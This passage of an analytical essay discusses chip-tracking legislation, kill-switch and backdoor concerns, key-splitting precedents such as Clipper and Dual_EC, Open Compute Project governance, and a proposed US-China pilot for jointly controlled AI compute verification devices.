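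The bill is nearly through Congress. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill already contained it in early November, when the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed approved its inclusion in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

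Foster already wants to go further than the current bill, which would only reveal where a diverted chip is. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, so whoever issues the licences could stop a diverted chip from working.

### Kill switches and hidden access

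In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in). He argued that hackers and hostile states would look for any built-in way to disable a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

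The security argument is sound, even though Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, because a secret that can disable a million chips is worth stealing. Petrie and colleagues concede that an extra processor with deep access to an AI chip gives attackers another target, and their design disables the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. Requiring four signatures makes the secret harder to steal but does not remove the mechanism for disabling chips. By Reber's own test, Fleet Intelligence has also become harder to defend, since some customers can no longer decline it. It is still much less than a kill switch if it can only read and report.

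On 31 July 2025, a few days before Reber wrote, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

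The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and China has a reason to steer its companies towards domestic chips whether or not one exists. Still, its worry about the future is reasonable, because the US Congress is debating whether to require tracking, and one of the sponsors wants to require operating licences next.

The two uses of compute verification, export enforcement and treaties, conflict. For export enforcement, only the United States has to trust the verification device, and secrecy about some details may help against smugglers. But a treaty would work only if China trusted the device too. The more American agencies use chip security features to watch other countries, the harder it will be to persuade those countries to accept a similar device for a treaty, even one with an open design.

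The specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most business computers, is a modest precedent for a way out. China long promoted a domestic alternative with Chinese ciphers. Version 2.0 of the TPM specification let manufacturers use different countries' ciphers, including Chinese ones, and China supported it when ISO and IEC adopted it in 2015. Rivals can evidently accept a common specification if it lets each of them use cryptography it trusts. But TPM makers still issue the keys that identify their own chips, so the compromise solved only part of the problem.

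### Surveillance by permission

Civil-liberties critics worry more about governments' power over their own citizens than about rivalry between states. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the organisations that were allowed to continue. A register of who owns advanced chips could grow into a record of how the owners use them, and governments could punish critics by withholding licences to compute.

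Petrie and colleagues would guard against this by putting the devices only in data centres, letting owners review all outgoing information, and having chips enforce rules locally so that less information needs to reach a regulator. They also suggest legal or even constitutional limits on the rules. They admit that governments could in principle use the technology for more efficient mass surveillance, but argue that a determined government could get much the same result by licensing cloud providers and ordering them to monitor their customers.

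That answer is only partly convincing. Cloud providers have lawyers who can challenge an order and staff who can leak it, while a chip applies whatever its firmware says. Limiting the devices to data centres also protects individuals less than it seems to, since a newspaper or campaign group that uses AI will usually rent chips in someone's data centre. The answer is a stronger argument against banning all verification, because the likely alternative is inspectors and reporting duties, which could expose more.

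The United States has tried dividing a sensitive key before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with a warrant. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. Critics saw little protection in this because both agencies belonged to the same government. Splitting a key does little if one person can order both holders to hand over their halves. The encryption method was also secret. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

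### The Open Compute Project

If an industry consortium took charge, the Open Compute Project would be an obvious candidate. Facebook founded it with several partners in 2011 to share designs for servers and data centres. It now has several hundred member companies, and its specifications cover racks, power supplies, cooling and security. Contributors grant royalty-free licences to the patents needed to implement their specifications, so competitors can build from them.

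Member companies elect the leaders of the technical projects, and governments have no votes. A steering committee drawn largely from the project leaders reviews proposed specifications. The board of directors above them includes people from companies such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Intel. AMD, Arm and Nvidia joined the board by appointment in October 2025.

A few American companies started the main security work. Microsoft contributed a root of trust called Cerberus in 2017. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia followed with Caliptra, which can require a signature from the chip's owner as well as its maker. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Tencent have been members and can read and use all of this work, but they did not lead these contributions. The text is open and participation is fairly broad, but the companies that build and buy the most hardware have done most of the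 drafting.

The Open Compute Project also has a scheme for certifying firmware, which Google and Microsoft helped launch in 2023. A device maker hires an approved security firm to examine its code, and the firm signs a short public report that identifies the exact firmware version by its hash. This is a useful model because buyers can use the hash to check that a device runs the reviewed code. Its weakness is that the maker chooses and pays the reviewer, as polluting factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before researchers changed the system.

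The consortium is well suited to writing the specification and comparing implementations, but would be a poor choice to hold the update keys for a treaty. Its directors work for companies whose products the device would monitor, and China would have no reason to think that an American company on the board could refuse an order from Washington.

### Dual_EC: a flaw that anyone could read about

The history of Dual_EC shows what can go wrong even when a specification is public. Dual_EC is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software needs for secret keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four approved methods.

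The method uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step the generator has a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and publishes most of the result as its random output, then calculates *sP* to get its next secret number. Someone who sees only the output should be unable to work out *s*.

But suppose the person who chose the constants knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person sees the output, recovers *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and multiplies by *d*:

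*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the generator's next secret number, and with it all later output. Anyone else would have to find *d* from *P* and *Q*, which is practically impossible.

Because the specification was open, outsiders could examine it. In August 2007, only 14 months after publication, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how such a trapdoor would work. They could not show that anyone had *d*, and they did not accuse the NSA of having it. NIST kept the method despite their finding. An appendix told users how to generate their own constants, but products had to use the official ones to pass NIST's certification. The security company RSA made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

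NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC until September 2013, after news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a standard. It removed the method from the final standard in June 2015, almost eight years after the Microsoft researchers' talk. E-mails that NIST released show that one of its cryptographers had asked about the origin of *Q* in 2004. An outside panel concluded in 2014 that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise and needed more cryptographers of its own.

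A trapdoor's builder may also lose control of it. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012 intruders changed *Q* in Juniper's code, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not disclose the problem until December 2015. The case supports Nvidia's warning about built-in access.

Outside researchers could find the possible trapdoor because the text was public, but they couldn't remove it or prove their suspicion. The institution that could remove it depended on the agency under suspicion. An open specification for compute could fail in the same way. To prevent that, independent reviewers would need their own money and the right to suspend a certificate until someone answers their objection. Whoever supplies a constant or a key should also have to prove where it came from.

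The US government does not appear to be planning much review of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. Their tasks would include writing regulations, processing licences and finding unlicensed exporters. The estimate includes no staff to examine the firmware of tracking tools.

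In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a better start, a three-year public programme of about $30 million that would develop verification hardware in the open, let independent experts look for backdoors, and leave industry to build the hardware to open specifications. Someone would still have to decide who signs updates once the hardware is in use, because they call for a secure way to update the devices but don't say who should approve the updates.

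### A pilot for rivals

Much of this dispute is about how rivals would behave, which a small trial could test better than another specification could. American and Chinese technical institutes could take one device with an open design, invite three other parties to hold keys with them, and run it for a year under a four-signature rule. The equipment would be cheap, since Petrie and colleagues expected in 2024 that a proof of concept built from ready-made parts would cost under $5,000 per unit.

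Each side would compile the code itself and choose which units to take apart. The organisers would then set tasks that put the rule under strain:

- approve a routine update
- repair a serious flaw within 72 hours
- catch a harmful change that a hired team has hidden in an update
- replace a key-holder that stops cooperating
- resolve a disagreement over a report

They would publish how long each task took and what the reviewers missed.

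If the key-holders repaired the flaw in time and caught the hidden change, and each side was then willing to run the device in one of its own working data centres, multilateral control would look much more practical. If urgent repairs took weeks, critics of joint control would have a strong case for letting the vendor issue temporary repairs that expire unless the other key-holders approve them. If both institutes found nothing wrong but their governments still refused to install the device, the obstacle would be political, and a more open specification would probably not help.

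Civil-liberties critics would learn from a pilot what the device can report, but not what a future government would do with the reports. That depends on laws about who may see them and for what purpose, and on courts willing to enforce those laws. A pilot would also do little to change the minds of people who want tracking for export control, since they can get most of what they want without China's agreement.

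The hardest task might be choosing the three other key-holders before the trial starts, because both governments would have to say whom they trust to break a tie.
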